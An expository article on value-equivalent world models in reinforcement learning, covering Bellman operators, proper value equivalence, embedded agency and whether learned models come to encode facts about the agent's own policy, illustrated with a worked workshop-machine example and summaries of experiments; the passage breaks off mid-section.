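# Value-equivalent world models and what they leave out about the agent itself

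## Planning with a learned model, and where the agent stands in it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some agents also learn a world model, a function that predicts what follows from their actions, and use it for planning or training. World models differ in how much they predict. The game-playing program MuZero plans with a model that predicts rewards, values and MuZero's likely moves, and the model's training does not require it to predict anything else. The theory behind such models is the value-equivalence principle, which holds that a model is good enough if it gives the same results as the true environment in the calculations used for planning.

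A model that meets this standard can omit any detail that makes no difference to reward, such as the colour of a wall or the sound of a motor. But the agent is part of the situation too, and its habits, internal settings and weak points can affect the reward it later collects. No single paper has settled whether a value-equivalent model comes to represent these features of the agent.

### Values, and whose values they are

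The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action in each state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1). "Markov" means that the next-state probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Discounting multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay.

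A policy, written π, gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Its value function gives, for each state, the expected discounted sum of future rewards when the agent starts there and follows the policy.

In a simple example, a workshop machine is either good or worn, and the agent can run it or service it. Running a good machine earns 9 and leaves it worn; running a worn machine earns 2 and leaves it worn; servicing earns nothing and leaves the machine good. The discount factor γ is 0.5. If the agent never services the machine, the value of a worn machine is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4. The value of a good machine is 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 11, because it is worn after one step.

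If the agent now services the machine whenever it is worn, the two values depend on each other: v(good) = 9 + 0.5 × v(worn), and v(worn) = 0 + 0.5 × v(good). Solving these gives v(good) = 12 and v(worn) = 6, so servicing is worthwhile from either state.

With millions of states nobody solves such equations by hand, and the usual tool is the Bellman operator. It takes any guess v about the values and returns a new guess, namely the reward now plus the discounted old guess for the next state. In the notation of Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the operator for a policy π is

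$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\right]$$

where A is an action drawn from π, S′ is the state that follows it, and the expectation averages over both. For the agent that never services, start from the guess that both states are worth 0. One application gives 9 for good and 2 for worn. The next gives 10 and 3, then 10.5 and 3.5, then 10.75 and 3.75, closing in on 11 and 4. Repeated application leads to the policy's value function from any other starting guess as well.

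Suppose, finally, that the agent tosses a coin whenever the machine is worn and services it only on heads. A worn machine is now worth 5.2 and a good one 11.6. A value always depends partly on what the agent will do later. The machine's rewards and transition rule are the same under all three policies, but a worn machine is worth 4, 5.2 or 6 depending on which one the agent follows.

Learning agents often act at random some of the time to find out what other actions do, so the coin-tosser is less odd than it looks. On-policy learning evaluates the policy that acts. Off-policy learning evaluates a different policy, using experience from the one that acts (the behaviour policy). If the agent has worked out that it should always service a worn machine but still tosses its coin to explore, on-policy learning will value a worn machine at 5.2, while off-policy learning about the better policy will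 value it at 6. Both numbers are correct, because a worn machine would be worth 6 to an agent that carried out its best plan but is worth 5.2 to this one.

### What a world model predicts

An agent usually starts out knowing neither the rewards nor the transition rule. Model-free methods estimate values directly from experience. Model-based methods, which Grimm and colleagues study, learn approximations of the rewards and transition rule and use them in the Bellman operator. Nothing in the workshop is random, so the agent can learn a perfect model from four observations, by trying each action once in each state. It can then compute the value of any policy, including policies it has never followed. The policy is an input to this calculation, and the model contains no information about which policy the agent actually follows.

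Researchers use "world model" in different senses. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey more than 400 works and find that computer-vision researchers often use the term for generators of video or 3D scenes, which they may judge by how faithful the frames look, while reinforcement-learning researchers want to know whether the model improves performance on a task. Their own definition is close to the second usage. They define a world model as one that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and is valuable for the decisions it makes possible. Their notation places the policy, the reward and the discount factor outside the model, whereas Grimm and colleagues count the reward function as half of the model.

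Both accounts leave the agent's policy outside the world model. Chu and colleagues reserve their highest capability level for systems that revise their own world model when its predictions keep failing, but even at that level they do not require the revised model to represent the system's policy.

Designers also choose what the model should predict accurately. The older approach is to predict observations, either the next camera image or an internal summary from which a decoder can rebuild the image. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the paper that introduced MuZero, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) object that planning at the level of pixels takes too much computation in large problems, and that a model that must be able to rebuild the image uses most of its capacity on detail that may not matter. The alternative is to drop the image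 as a target. The latent state, the internal vector on which a learned model runs its predictions, then need not match the image or the true state of the environment, as long as the predictions relevant to planning are accurate.

If the agent sees the workshop machine through a 10,000-pixel camera mounted above it, a model that predicts the next image has to get the shadows and the forklift passing behind right, but a model that predicts reward and value only has to represent whether the machine is good or worn.

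Training a model to predict values instead of images gives it, as a side effect, some information about the agent's behaviour, because a value depends on what the agent tends to do after the given action. The next image doesn't depend on this later behaviour, so a model trained to predict it gets no such information from its targets. The information in a value is very compressed, and the number alone does not separate the machine's properties from the agent's behaviour. For example, a worn machine worth 5.2 may be one that earns 2 per run with a coin-tossing agent, or one that earns 2.6 per run with an agent that never services anything.

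### The agent outside the world, and inside it

All of this assumes that the agent and environment are separate, with actions going one way and observations and rewards coming back. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) calls this assumption "dualistic" and describes it as ubiquitous in reinforcement learning. Under this assumption, neither side can reach the internals of the other's computing device. Researchers usually draw the line close around the decision-maker, so a robot's motors and battery count as part of the environment, and a Markov decision process can represent a low battery as a feature of the state. The agent's side then contains only the policy and the parameters that produce it, which in a neural network are the adjustable numerical weights.

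*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that no real agent fits this picture. It contrasts Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself.

The mathematical counterpart of Alexei is AIXI, an idealised agent due to Marcus Hutter, which considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it cannot be among the environments it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI also treats its own policy as fixed. Its actions respond to what it perceives, but it assumes that nothing in the environment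 can overwrite the policy.

Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the environment it models and that the environment can change it. According to Demski and Garrabrant, embedded agents lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

Being part of the world makes it hard for an agent to compare actions. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to rewards. For Emmy, her own action is another fact about the world, and if she knows herself well enough, she may know it in advance. Suppose she can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and is certain she will take the five. A common way to evaluate taking the ten is to condition on that action, but it has probability zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Forcing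 the agent to act at random occasionally avoids this problem, but the agent then learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action routinely. More self-knowledge therefore may not lead to better planning.

Size is another obstacle. A fully detailed model of the environment would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself, and it would also have to cover the rest of the world. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." This argument rules out a complete, detailed copy but not a summary. They allow that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. The size argument has even less force against a value-equivalent model, which is a summary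 by design. The question for such a model is whether the summary still includes the agent.

Naturalized induction is Demski and Garrabrant's term for the problem of learning a world model that includes the learner. In AIXI, the environment has a designated place for the agent, but a physical description of the world has no such place because the agent is just part of the physics. In one proposal they discuss, the agent has knowledge of itself from introspection, a set of hypotheses about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. They are not sure this is the right structure, and remark that nobody imagines babies learning this way.

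A blunter remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its perceptions, as a single sequence. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* describes this as the most direct way to turn AIXI into an embedded agent, and notes that people have usually assumed, without proof, that it fails. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Saurous, Sacramento and Agüera y Arcas (2025) build a framework on this kind of self-prediction. Their reason is that other agents form beliefs about what the agent will do, so it has to model itself as part of the environment to predict them well.

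Demski and Garrabrant's survey of obstacles to a theory is informal and reports no experiments, and AIXI cannot be run, so neither shows how much dualism affects the agents people actually train. Dualism does little harm to a finished Go program, because no stone on the board can change the network's weights. The assumption starts to cause problems when the world can change the agent, or when how the world responds depends on what kind of agent is acting in it. Leike and colleagues built small test worlds of both kinds, so the problem can appear in simple settings.

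### Behaviour, parameters and vulnerabilities

Three kinds of facts are at issue, and people handle all of them without much theory. One is behaviour, which is what the agent will actually do rather than what it would do at its best. For example, someone who knows they always press the snooze button twice sets the alarm twenty minutes early.

Parameters are the internal settings that produce an agent's behaviour, and they matter to a plan when they can change while the agent carries it out. For example, a driver planning an overnight trip knows their reactions will be slower at four in the morning, so they book a motel.

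An agent's vulnerabilities are the situations in which it reliably does badly, whether they arise by accident or someone arranges them. An agent that knows its vulnerabilities can plan to avoid them, just as a gambler who can't walk past the casino without going in takes another street.

In each case, one small fact about the planner changes the plan. Value equivalence doesn't require a model to include such facts. It requires only that the model get rewards and values right for the policies the agent will evaluate with it. The questions are whether training to that standard still puts facts about the agent into the model in a form that planning can use, and what kind of task an agent would fail without them.

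## Value equivalence and how much it lets a model omit

Most model-based agents fit a model to the transitions they have seen, then plan with it. The fitting gives an error about the wall behind a machine the same weight as an equal error about the machine. In 2013, before MuZero existed, Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues objected to this and proposed value-aware model learning, which scores a model by how much its errors distort the values computed from it. An agent that is still learning does not know the best policy's value function, which would be the obvious one to use for scoring, so the original method guards against the worst case over a family of possible value functions. A 2018 version uses the agent's current estimate instead.

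That work is mainly about how to find a good model. Grimm and colleagues asked which models are equally good for planning, and they call their theory complementary to that work.

### The definition

Choose a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, where each function assigns a number to every state. Two models are value equivalent with respect to Π and 𝒱 if

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

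where the plain and the marked 𝒯 are the Bellman operators of the two models. An agent that evaluates only those policies, and applies the operator only to those functions, gets the same numbers from either model. Usually one of the two is the true environment, and the question is which learned models are equivalent to it.

In the workshop example with a discount factor of 0.5, suppose Π contains only the policy of never servicing the machine, and 𝒱 contains only that policy's value function, which is 11 for a good machine and 4 for a worn one. The true Bellman operator returns the same two values. Suppose a model has a good machine earning 5.5 per run and never wearing out, while a worn machine behaves as it really does. This model returns 5.5 + 0.5 × 11 = 11 for the good machine and 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 for the worn one. Its errors about wear and reward cancel, so it is value equivalent to the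 real workshop for this policy and this function.

Adding to 𝒱 the function that assigns 0 to both states exposes the model's error. For a good machine, the true operator then gives 9, but the model gives 5.5. A new policy can also expose the error. If the agent services worn machines, the true values are 12 for a good machine and 6 for a worn one. The true operator leaves these values unchanged, but the model returns 5.5 + 0.5 × 12 = 11.5 for a good machine.

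Grimm and colleagues prove that enlarging the set of policies Π or the set of functions 𝒱 can remove models from the value-equivalent class but can never add one. The true environment is value equivalent for any choice of Π and 𝒱, so it stays in the class as long as the agent can represent it. When Π contains all policies and 𝒱 contains all functions, only the true environment remains, so the model can no longer omit anything. An agent that cannot represent the true environment then has no value-equivalent model.

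### Counting the freedom that remains

How quickly the class of value-equivalent models shrinks is easiest to see when the rewards are known and the agent has to learn only the transition rule. With 10 states and 2 actions, the rule is a table of 20 rows, one for each state-action pair, with 10 probabilities in each row. Each row sums to one, so nine of its probabilities determine the tenth, which leaves 20 × 9 = 180 free numbers.

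Each pairing of a policy with a function then adds one equation per state. For m policies and k functions, Grimm and colleagues bound the number of dimensions that remain:

$$\dim \le |S|\,\bigl(|S||A| - mk\bigr)$$

Here |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. The functions must be linearly independent, and at each state no policy's action probabilities may be a combination of the others'. The policies "always take the first action" and "always take the second action" qualify, so m = 2. Five functions then leave at most 10 × (20 − 10) = 100 dimensions. Ten functions leave 10 × (20 − 20) = 0 dimensions, so only the true table remains.

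The bound is slightly loose. With no functions, it gives 200 instead of 180 because its proof does not use the fact that each row sums to one. Including that constraint lowers the bound for five functions to 80, unless some combination of the five is constant across all states.

The formula multiplies the number of policies by the number of functions, so each new function removes 20 dimensions with two policies and 10 with one. If the only policy always takes the first action, the bound never falls below 100, however many functions the designer adds, because that policy gives no information about what the second action does.

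Two policies are also enough here, because at every state any other policy is a mixture of "always first" and "always second". A model that is right for those two is therefore right for all policies, including random ones. Similarly, if the model has the rewards right, a function that is a weighted sum of functions already in 𝒱 adds no new requirement. An agent whose value estimates are all weighted sums of five features therefore cannot tell apart two models that agree on those features. With 10 states and 2 actions, such an agent's model could be wrong about the transitions in dozens of independent ways without changing its planning.

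### Proper value equivalence

Most functions of the state are not the value function of any policy. No way of running the workshop makes a good machine worth −3, for example, so a model's result on a function with that value seems a strange thing to test. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed such tests. A model is proper value equivalent with respect to Π if

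$$\tilde{v}_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

that is, if each considered policy has the same value function in the model as in the environment. They reach this definition by comparing models after k applications of the Bellman operator instead of one, and letting k grow. Repeated application turns any starting function into the policy's value function, so in the limit the choice of 𝒱 no longer matters and the designer has only the policies to choose.

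The model in which a good machine never wears out passes this test for the policy of never servicing, since a reward of 5.5 per run forever has a value of 11. Grimm and colleagues use the same trick in their proofs. They compare a ring of states, which the agent travels around, with a "false ring" in which every state leads back to itself and gives just enough reward to reproduce the original value.

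Considering every policy rules out all such models in some environments but not in others. It does so in the two-state workshop, because the values of the four deterministic policies (those that never randomise) are enough to determine every reward and transition. In other environments, many models remain. The 2020 paper by Grimm and colleagues gives an example with three states. Entering state 1 earns a reward of 1, and states 2 and 3 both lead straight back to state 1 whatever the agent does, so states 2 and 3 have the same value under every policy. A model must give the correct probability of staying in state 1 for each action, but it can divide the remaining probability between states 2 and 3 in any way. Testing the model on a function equal to 1 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere would reveal an incorrect split, but no policy has that value function.

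In 2021, Grimm and colleagues trained models to match the values of a wide range of policies in "four rooms", a small grid of connected rooms with a reward in one corner. In one of the trained models, the agent often moved diagonally, which the real grid does not allow, but the resulting errors in the values roughly cancelled out.

### Why planning still works

If a model is proper value equivalent for all policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment. Suppose it were not. Then some other policy would have a higher real value in at least one state. Because the model gives every policy its real value, that other policy would also have a higher value in the model, which contradicts the assumption that the first policy is optimal in the model.

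The argument uses only policies that could turn out to be optimal. A Markov decision process of this kind always has an optimal deterministic policy, so the model only needs to be right about deterministic policies. This can be a strictly weaker requirement than being right about all policies. Grimm and colleagues construct an environment with three states and a false model of it that agree on every deterministic policy but disagree on one that chooses actions at random. The random policy can move back and forth between two of the states, which no deterministic policy does. The model is wrong about the consequences of this movement, but the error doesn't affect a planner that looks for the best deterministic policy.

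Dropping even one deterministic policy removes the guarantee. In the workshop, imagine a model that is correct except that servicing a worn machine does nothing. Three of the four deterministic policies have the right values in this model:

| Policy | True values (good, worn) | Values in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always run | 11, 4 | 11, 4 |
| Service when good, run when worn | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Always service | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
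| Run when good, service when worn | 12, 6 | 9, 0 |

This model is wrong only about the best policy. An agent planning with it would always run the machine, and would earn 4 instead of 6 from a worn machine. In general, nobody knows in advance which policy is best or, therefore, which one is safe to leave out.

Checking a model against every policy is rarely possible. An environment with ten states and two actions already has 1,024 deterministic policies, and the four-rooms grid has about 4 × 10⁶². Practical methods use far fewer, and Grimm and colleagues connect MuZero's training loss to the values of just one, MuZero's current policy.

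### What a model may leave out

The 2021 paper also gives a condition under which a model can be wrong about part of the world and still give the correct values for every considered policy. Suppose each state has two parts, x and y, and the value under every considered policy depends only on x. In the workshop, let x be the condition of the machine and y the state of a wall lamp that switches on or off at every step and doesn't affect the machine. Let the considered policies be the ones that ignore the lamp. If the agent services worn machines, a worn machine has a value of 6 whether the lamp is on or off.

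Now build a false model. Keep the true rewards, and keep the true probabilities for the next x given the current state and action. But make the next y always "off". For any considered policy, applying the model's Bellman operator to the true value function gives

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi[v_\pi](x,y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r((x,y),A) + \gamma\, v_\pi(X') \,\right]$$

where X′ is the next x. The next y has dropped out, because the value does not depend on it. The true environment has the same rewards and the same probabilities for X′, so the true operator gives the same result, and the true operator leaves v_π unchanged. Hence the model's operator leaves v_π unchanged too. A Bellman operator has only one function that it leaves unchanged, namely the policy's value function in that model. So the policy has the same value function in the model as in reality.

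Suppose an agent services a worn machine whose lamp is on. The model predicts a reward of 0 now and a good machine with the lamp off next, which gives the correct value, 0 + 0.5 × 12 = 6. The value would still be correct if the model had the lamp always on or blinking at random, because the calculation doesn't use the lamp's next state, so the model can give y any dynamics.

The original form of value equivalence, applied with all functions, rules out a model with a broken lamp, because a function that equals 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off distinguishes that model from the real workshop. Grimm and colleagues use a function of this kind to prove that the proper version accepts strictly more models.

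The result depends on which policies are considered. Suppose the agent services worn machines only when the lamp is on. The lamp still has no effect on the machine, but a worn machine is now worth 6 with the lamp on and 5 with it off, because with the lamp off the agent runs the machine once more, for a reward of 2, before servicing it. The model in which the lamp is always off gives 5.5 and 4. That model is proper value equivalent for the policies that ignore the lamp, but not for a set that also includes this policy. What a model has to predict therefore depends partly on the agent's habits, including pointless ones. In the workshop, a planner that considers only policies that ignore the lamp still loses no value, because one of the best policies ignores it.

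### What a model may not merge

The converse follows directly from Grimm and colleagues' definition, though they do not state it as a theorem. In many learned models, an encoder, the part of the network that processes the input, turns each state into a latent state, and the model computes values from the latent state alone. Suppose the encoder merges two states by giving them the same latent state, and a considered policy has different values in the two. The model then computes the same value for both, which can match at most one of the true values, so the model is not proper value equivalent. It is also not value equivalent in the original sense if 𝒱 includes this policy's value function, because the true Bellman operator returns that function unchanged, with its two different values.

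For the agent that never services, the value of a good machine is 11 and the value of a worn one is 4. A model that merges the two states must give both the same value. The best compromise is 7.5, which is wrong by 3.5 in each state.

The condition requires exact equivalence, but training only reduces average error. If two states differ in value by Δ, and a fraction q of the training examples for the pair come from one of them, the best single prediction for both has a mean squared error of q(1 − q)Δ². For good and worn machines, Δ is 7, so merging them gives an error of 12.25 if they are equally common, but only about 0.49 if one makes up a hundredth of the examples. Training therefore does little to make a model separate a rare state from a common one, even when mistaking the rare state for the common one would be disastrous.

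The encoder must distinguish situations that differ in value, including those that differ only in a fact about the agent. Suppose the agent's arm can jam permanently, after which servicing has no effect. Under the policy of servicing worn machines, a worn machine is worth 6 with a working arm and 0 with a jammed one, since the agent keeps trying to service the machine and never earns anything. The encoder therefore has to keep these two situations apart.

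This forces the model to draw a distinction, which requires much less than a concept of self. Suppose the machine's access panel can also jam, with exactly the same consequences as a jam in the agent's arm. The encoder may then map both faults to the same latent state, because no considered policy has a different value in the two cases. The model would be fully value equivalent but contain no information about whether the fault was in the agent or the machine. If the agent could also call a mechanic who repairs panels but not arms, policies that use the mechanic would have different values in the two cases, so the encoder would have to separate them. Even then, the model would only need to represent two kinds of fault with different remedies, and would not need to represent that one of them is in the agent.

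### Whether leaving things out helps

Grimm and colleagues use the three-state problem to show how omission can help a model with limited capacity. From state 1, action a leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Action b leads to them with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The agent is rewarded only for entering state 1, so action a is better. The agent's model has just one adjustable number per action, the probability of state 2, and it splits the remaining probability equally between states 1 and 3.

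The standard way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which makes the observed transitions as probable as possible. For action a, this sets the probability of reaching state 2 to the true 0.4, which leaves 0.3 for staying in state 1. For action b, the fitted model happens to match all the true probabilities, including the 0.4 for staying. An agent that plans with this model chooses b, the worse action. Fitting the model to values instead sets the probability of staying under action a to 0.5, the highest this kind of model allows. The agent then correctly chooses a, even though the model describes that action poorly, with a probability of 0 for reaching state 2.

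They then compared value-equivalent models with maximum-likelihood models on three small tasks: four rooms; "catch", in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball; and "cart-pole", in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. For cart-pole, they replaced the maximum-likelihood model with one that minimised the squared error of the predicted next state, which plays the same role. They trained both kinds of model on the same million transitions, collected by a random policy, and scored the resulting policies in the real task. They restricted the models' capacity by limiting the rank of the transition tables or network layers, which is roughly the number of independent patterns a prediction can combine. Over 30 runs, the value-equivalent models led to better policies, with the biggest advantage where capacity was tightest.

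In some of these tests, the value-equivalent models were trained with information that the maximum-likelihood models lacked. 𝒱 consisted of the exact value functions of randomly chosen policies, which the experimenters calculated from the true environment. This information does not explain the whole advantage, because the value-equivalent models also did much better in tests where 𝒱 contained only functions that the agent could represent, such as randomly initialised neural networks in cart-pole.

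In the 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues also tested whether a more permissive standard helps further. In the Four Rooms environment, they trained some models to predict values correctly for all policies and others to do so only for deterministic ones. As they reduced the models' capacity, the models with the weaker requirement produced better plans. This fits the theory, since more models meet the weaker requirement, and a small network is therefore more likely to be able to represent one of them.

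Irrelevant detail can also outweigh the relevant part of the data. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from outside classic reinforcement learning, in which an agent must choose which of two computer programs to run. The first succeeds with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3. Each also produces a log with ten yes-or-no entries unrelated to success, each of which is "yes" with probability 0.1 for the first program and 0.9 for the second. A simple model that describes each program by a single rate is fitted to success and the log entries together. It estimates about 0.16 for the first program and 0.85 for the second, so an agent using it always picks the worse program. If the same model is fitted only to success, the agent picks the better one.

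Lee and colleagues also trained a language model on 5,000 pairs of real programs to predict which program in each pair would score higher, without predicting how either would run. It was right on 79.4% of 12,438 new pairs, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models. The general-purpose models had no training on such pairs, so the gap reflects the training as well as the choice of what to predict.

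Planning with a model that omits irrelevant features should also be more robust when those features change. Alver and Precup (2023) tested this in *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning*. Their standard is looser than proper value equivalence because a model qualifies if planning with it yields a policy that is optimal in the real environment, even if the model's values are wrong. A minimal partial model meets this standard and contains only the features it needs. In their example, a squirrel has to reach a nut while a fast hawk patrols overhead. The model needs the squirrel's position, the hawk's position and the hawk's direction, but it can omit the clouds, the wind and the weather. The squirrel is the agent, and the model includes its position for the same reason it includes the hawk's, which is that planning requires it.

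In their main experiment an agent had to reach a goal in one room while coloured balls moved about in another room, where they could not affect it. Alver and Precup compared three agents:

- In the regular agent, both the value estimates and the model's predictions shaped the encoder during training.
- In another agent, only the value estimates shaped the encoder.
- The last agent had the same value-shaped encoder, and it also trained with balls of four different colours.

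All three agents learned the original task. When the experimenters removed the balls, the regular agent failed completely, although nothing relevant to its task had changed. The agent with the value-shaped encoder did better, and the one that had also seen several colours did better still. This last agent also handled balls and boxes in new colours. Its performance stayed close to optimal when it planned further ahead, while the regular agent's dropped sharply. These results are averages over 25 runs, and the agents ranked similarly on several Procgen video games.

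The comparison between the regular agent and the one with the value-shaped encoder is the most informative, because only the encoder's training differs. The last agent's larger advantage comes partly from its more varied experience. Alver and Precup acknowledge that they have only rules of thumb for training such models and no method that guarantees a minimal one.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, varied where a model's errors fell and measured how often an agent succeeded when planning with it. The agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid. Twelve numbers describe the state, and only six of them matter to the task. The researchers built 48 models by adding noise to the true rules, choosing how much fell on the relevant and irrelevant numbers, and trained seven more from data. Across all 55 models, planning success had a rank correlation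 of only −0.25 with total prediction error, but −0.84 with error on the six relevant numbers, where −1 would mean that a larger error always went with less success. Two models had almost the same total error (0.151 and 0.152), but the one whose errors fell on irrelevant numbers succeeded 97% of the time, while the one whose errors fell mostly on relevant numbers succeeded 37% of the time.

This result was partly built in, because the planner read only the relevant numbers and noise in the others could not affect it, but the size of the effect is still informative. A feature that a model can safely omit may also become necessary when the task changes. One of the irrelevant numbers, for example, was a colour that stayed fixed throughout each attempt. Wang and colleagues then changed the task so that the colour showed which of two exits was the goal and which was a trap. A model with a noisy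 colour succeeded 97% of the time on the old task and 82% of the time on the new one. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, that nobody can say how faithful a model is without first specifying which policies and values it has to serve.

Neither measure of error reliably ranked the seven models trained from data. When Wang and colleagues removed the irrelevant numbers from the training objective, success fell to 4%, compared with 75% for ordinary training. They explain that the model's predictions drifted away from the training data. The network still took all twelve numbers as input, so when it planned several steps ahead, its own untrained outputs were fed back in as inputs. A model that omits a feature from its targets must also omit it from its inputs, or at least learn to make predictions that don't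 depend on it.

Another of their trained models failed because its training data, 12,000 random moves, almost never included picking up the key. Its average error was small on each of the twelve numbers, but at the moment of picking up the key it predicted 0.19 for the "carrying the key" number, and the door required more than 0.5. The door therefore stayed shut in every plan, and in every attempt the agent wandered around the first room until time ran out.

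## What it means for a model to represent the agent that uses it

A model that learns the coin-tosser's value of 5.2 for a worn machine has learned a number that partly reflects the coin-tossing, but it would be odd to say that the model represents the habit. To decide what would count as representing it, we first have to settle what the model is a model of, and then what must be true of its latent state.

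### Environment, agent, or both together

People usually sort world models by the variables they predict, such as images or rewards. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, argue that another distinction comes first. An agent and its environment exchange a stream of actions and observations, and a predictive model can be about any of three things:

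- A model of the environment predicts observations from actions. In the workshop, it predicts that servicing a worn machine leaves it good.
- A model of the agent predicts actions from observations. For the coin-tosser, it predicts a service half the time when the machine is worn.
- A model of the joint process predicts the stream that agent and environment produce together. Nobody supplies the actions, so the model has to predict those too. For the coin-tosser, it predicts that a worn machine will be good at the next step half the time.

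To find the smallest model of each kind, Baltieri and colleagues group histories into predictive states. A history is everything the agent has done and observed so far, and two histories belong to the same state if they lead to the same predictions. For the environment, histories h and h′ belong together if

$$\Pr(\text{future observations} \mid \text{future actions}, h) = \Pr(\text{future observations} \mid \text{future actions}, h')$$

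for every possible sequence of future actions. In the workshop, all histories that end with a good machine fall into one environment state, however the machine came to be good. For the agent, actions and observations swap places in the formula. For the joint process, the model predicts both from the history alone.

An example from the same paper shows that these groupings can differ enormously in size. A hidden switch is set to 0 or 1. The agent can reset the switch to a new random setting or hold it as it is. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the switch that is wrong with a fixed probability, say 0.1.

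Suppose the agent resets the switch and reads 1. The switch is then at 1 with probability 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If the agent holds and reads 1 again, the odds rise to 81 to 1, and every further 1 multiplies them by nine. The chance that the next hold will give a 1 is 0.82 after one reading of 1, 0.890 after two and 0.899 after three. It keeps rising towards 0.9 without reaching it. Each length of streak therefore needs its own predictive state, and since an agent could hold forever, a full model of this environment has infinitely many states.

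The agent in the example never holds for long. It resets, holds once, holds a second time only if the first hold gave a reading of 1, and then starts again. Three states are enough to model this agent: about to reset, about to hold for the first time, and about to hold for the second time. The joint process has five, because predicting the readings also requires the probability that the switch is at 1:

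| What the agent is about to do | Latest readings | Chance the switch is at 1 | Chance the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | any | irrelevant | 0.5 |
| Hold for the first time | 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Hold for the first time | 0 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Hold for the second time | 1, then 1 | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| Hold for the second time | 0, then 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

One can also build an environment model that has to be right only about actions this agent might take. Baltieri and colleagues call such a model support-restricted, where the "support" is the set of actions with more than zero probability. If someone queries the model about any other action, it outputs a failure symbol from then on. In the example, the support-restricted model has six states, the five in the table and one for failure. Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint model always determines the support-restricted environment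 model, which has at most one more state than the joint model. There is no such general relation between the joint model and the full environment model.

The six-state model is nominally about the switch, but it reflects the agent's routine throughout. An engineer who found the cycle of resets and holds in a trained network might easily mistake it for a property of the switch. Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact model learned from an agent's own experience may encode the agent and the environment together.

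The same should hold for value-equivalent models, although this inference combines definitions from two literatures and neither has proved it. Suppose each reading of 1 earns a point. In the situations the agent reaches, the value of its routine depends only on which of the five joint states it is in, so a five-state model can give all those values correctly. Now suppose the considered policies also include always holding. With a discount factor of 0.5, that policy is worth 1.64 after one reading of 1, 1.780 after two and 1.798 after three, and no finite number of states can cover every streak. When few policies are considered, a model can therefore rely on the agent's routine in place of knowledge about the world.

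### Absorbed, recoverable and used

A model can have information about the agent mixed into it without being able to use that information. We can distinguish three grades of representation, each with its own test.

A fact about the agent is *absorbed* if it shifts the model's predictions but the latent state doesn't represent it. The test is to train the same kind of model on data from different behaviour policies and compare the results. For example, a workshop model that predicts a machine's next condition without the action as an input will learn that a worn machine becomes good with probability 0 if the agent never services it, 0.5 if the agent decides by tossing a coin, and 1 if the agent always services it. A model that takes the action as an input learns the same rule from any agent that tries both actions in both conditions.

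*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows how an agent's behaviour can change what a network retains. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. It sees its location at every step but the signal only once, so at first it has to remember the colour. Once it has settled on one path for green and another for purple, its location reveals the colour, and the network can stop retaining the signal. Arriving at the green goal always earns +1 under this policy, but the agent may earn −1 if something else puts it there. Suau and colleagues call this effect policy confounding, because the policy creates the correlation between location and reward.

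They then added ice that pushes the agent from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, an on-policy method, first improved on the icy maze, then got worse as they committed to their preferred paths. Agents trained with DQN, an off-policy method that learns from a store of past experience, kept coping with the ice when the store held 100,000 steps. When it held only the latest 10,000, nearly all from similar policies, they got worse too. These results are averages over ten runs in a toy maze, and the agents learned policies and values, not world models. But the confounding is in the data, so a world model trained on the same data could make the same mistake. *Breaking Habits* (2025) cites five other studies with evidence of policy confounding.

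A fact is *recoverable* if a simple function can read it out of the latent state. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a small model trained to predict the fact from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. A probe can only find facts that vary, such as whether the arm has jammed. If an agent services every worn machine it meets, this habit is the same in every latent state, so a probe cannot detect it. Fixed habits and fixed parameters therefore require the comparison across policies.

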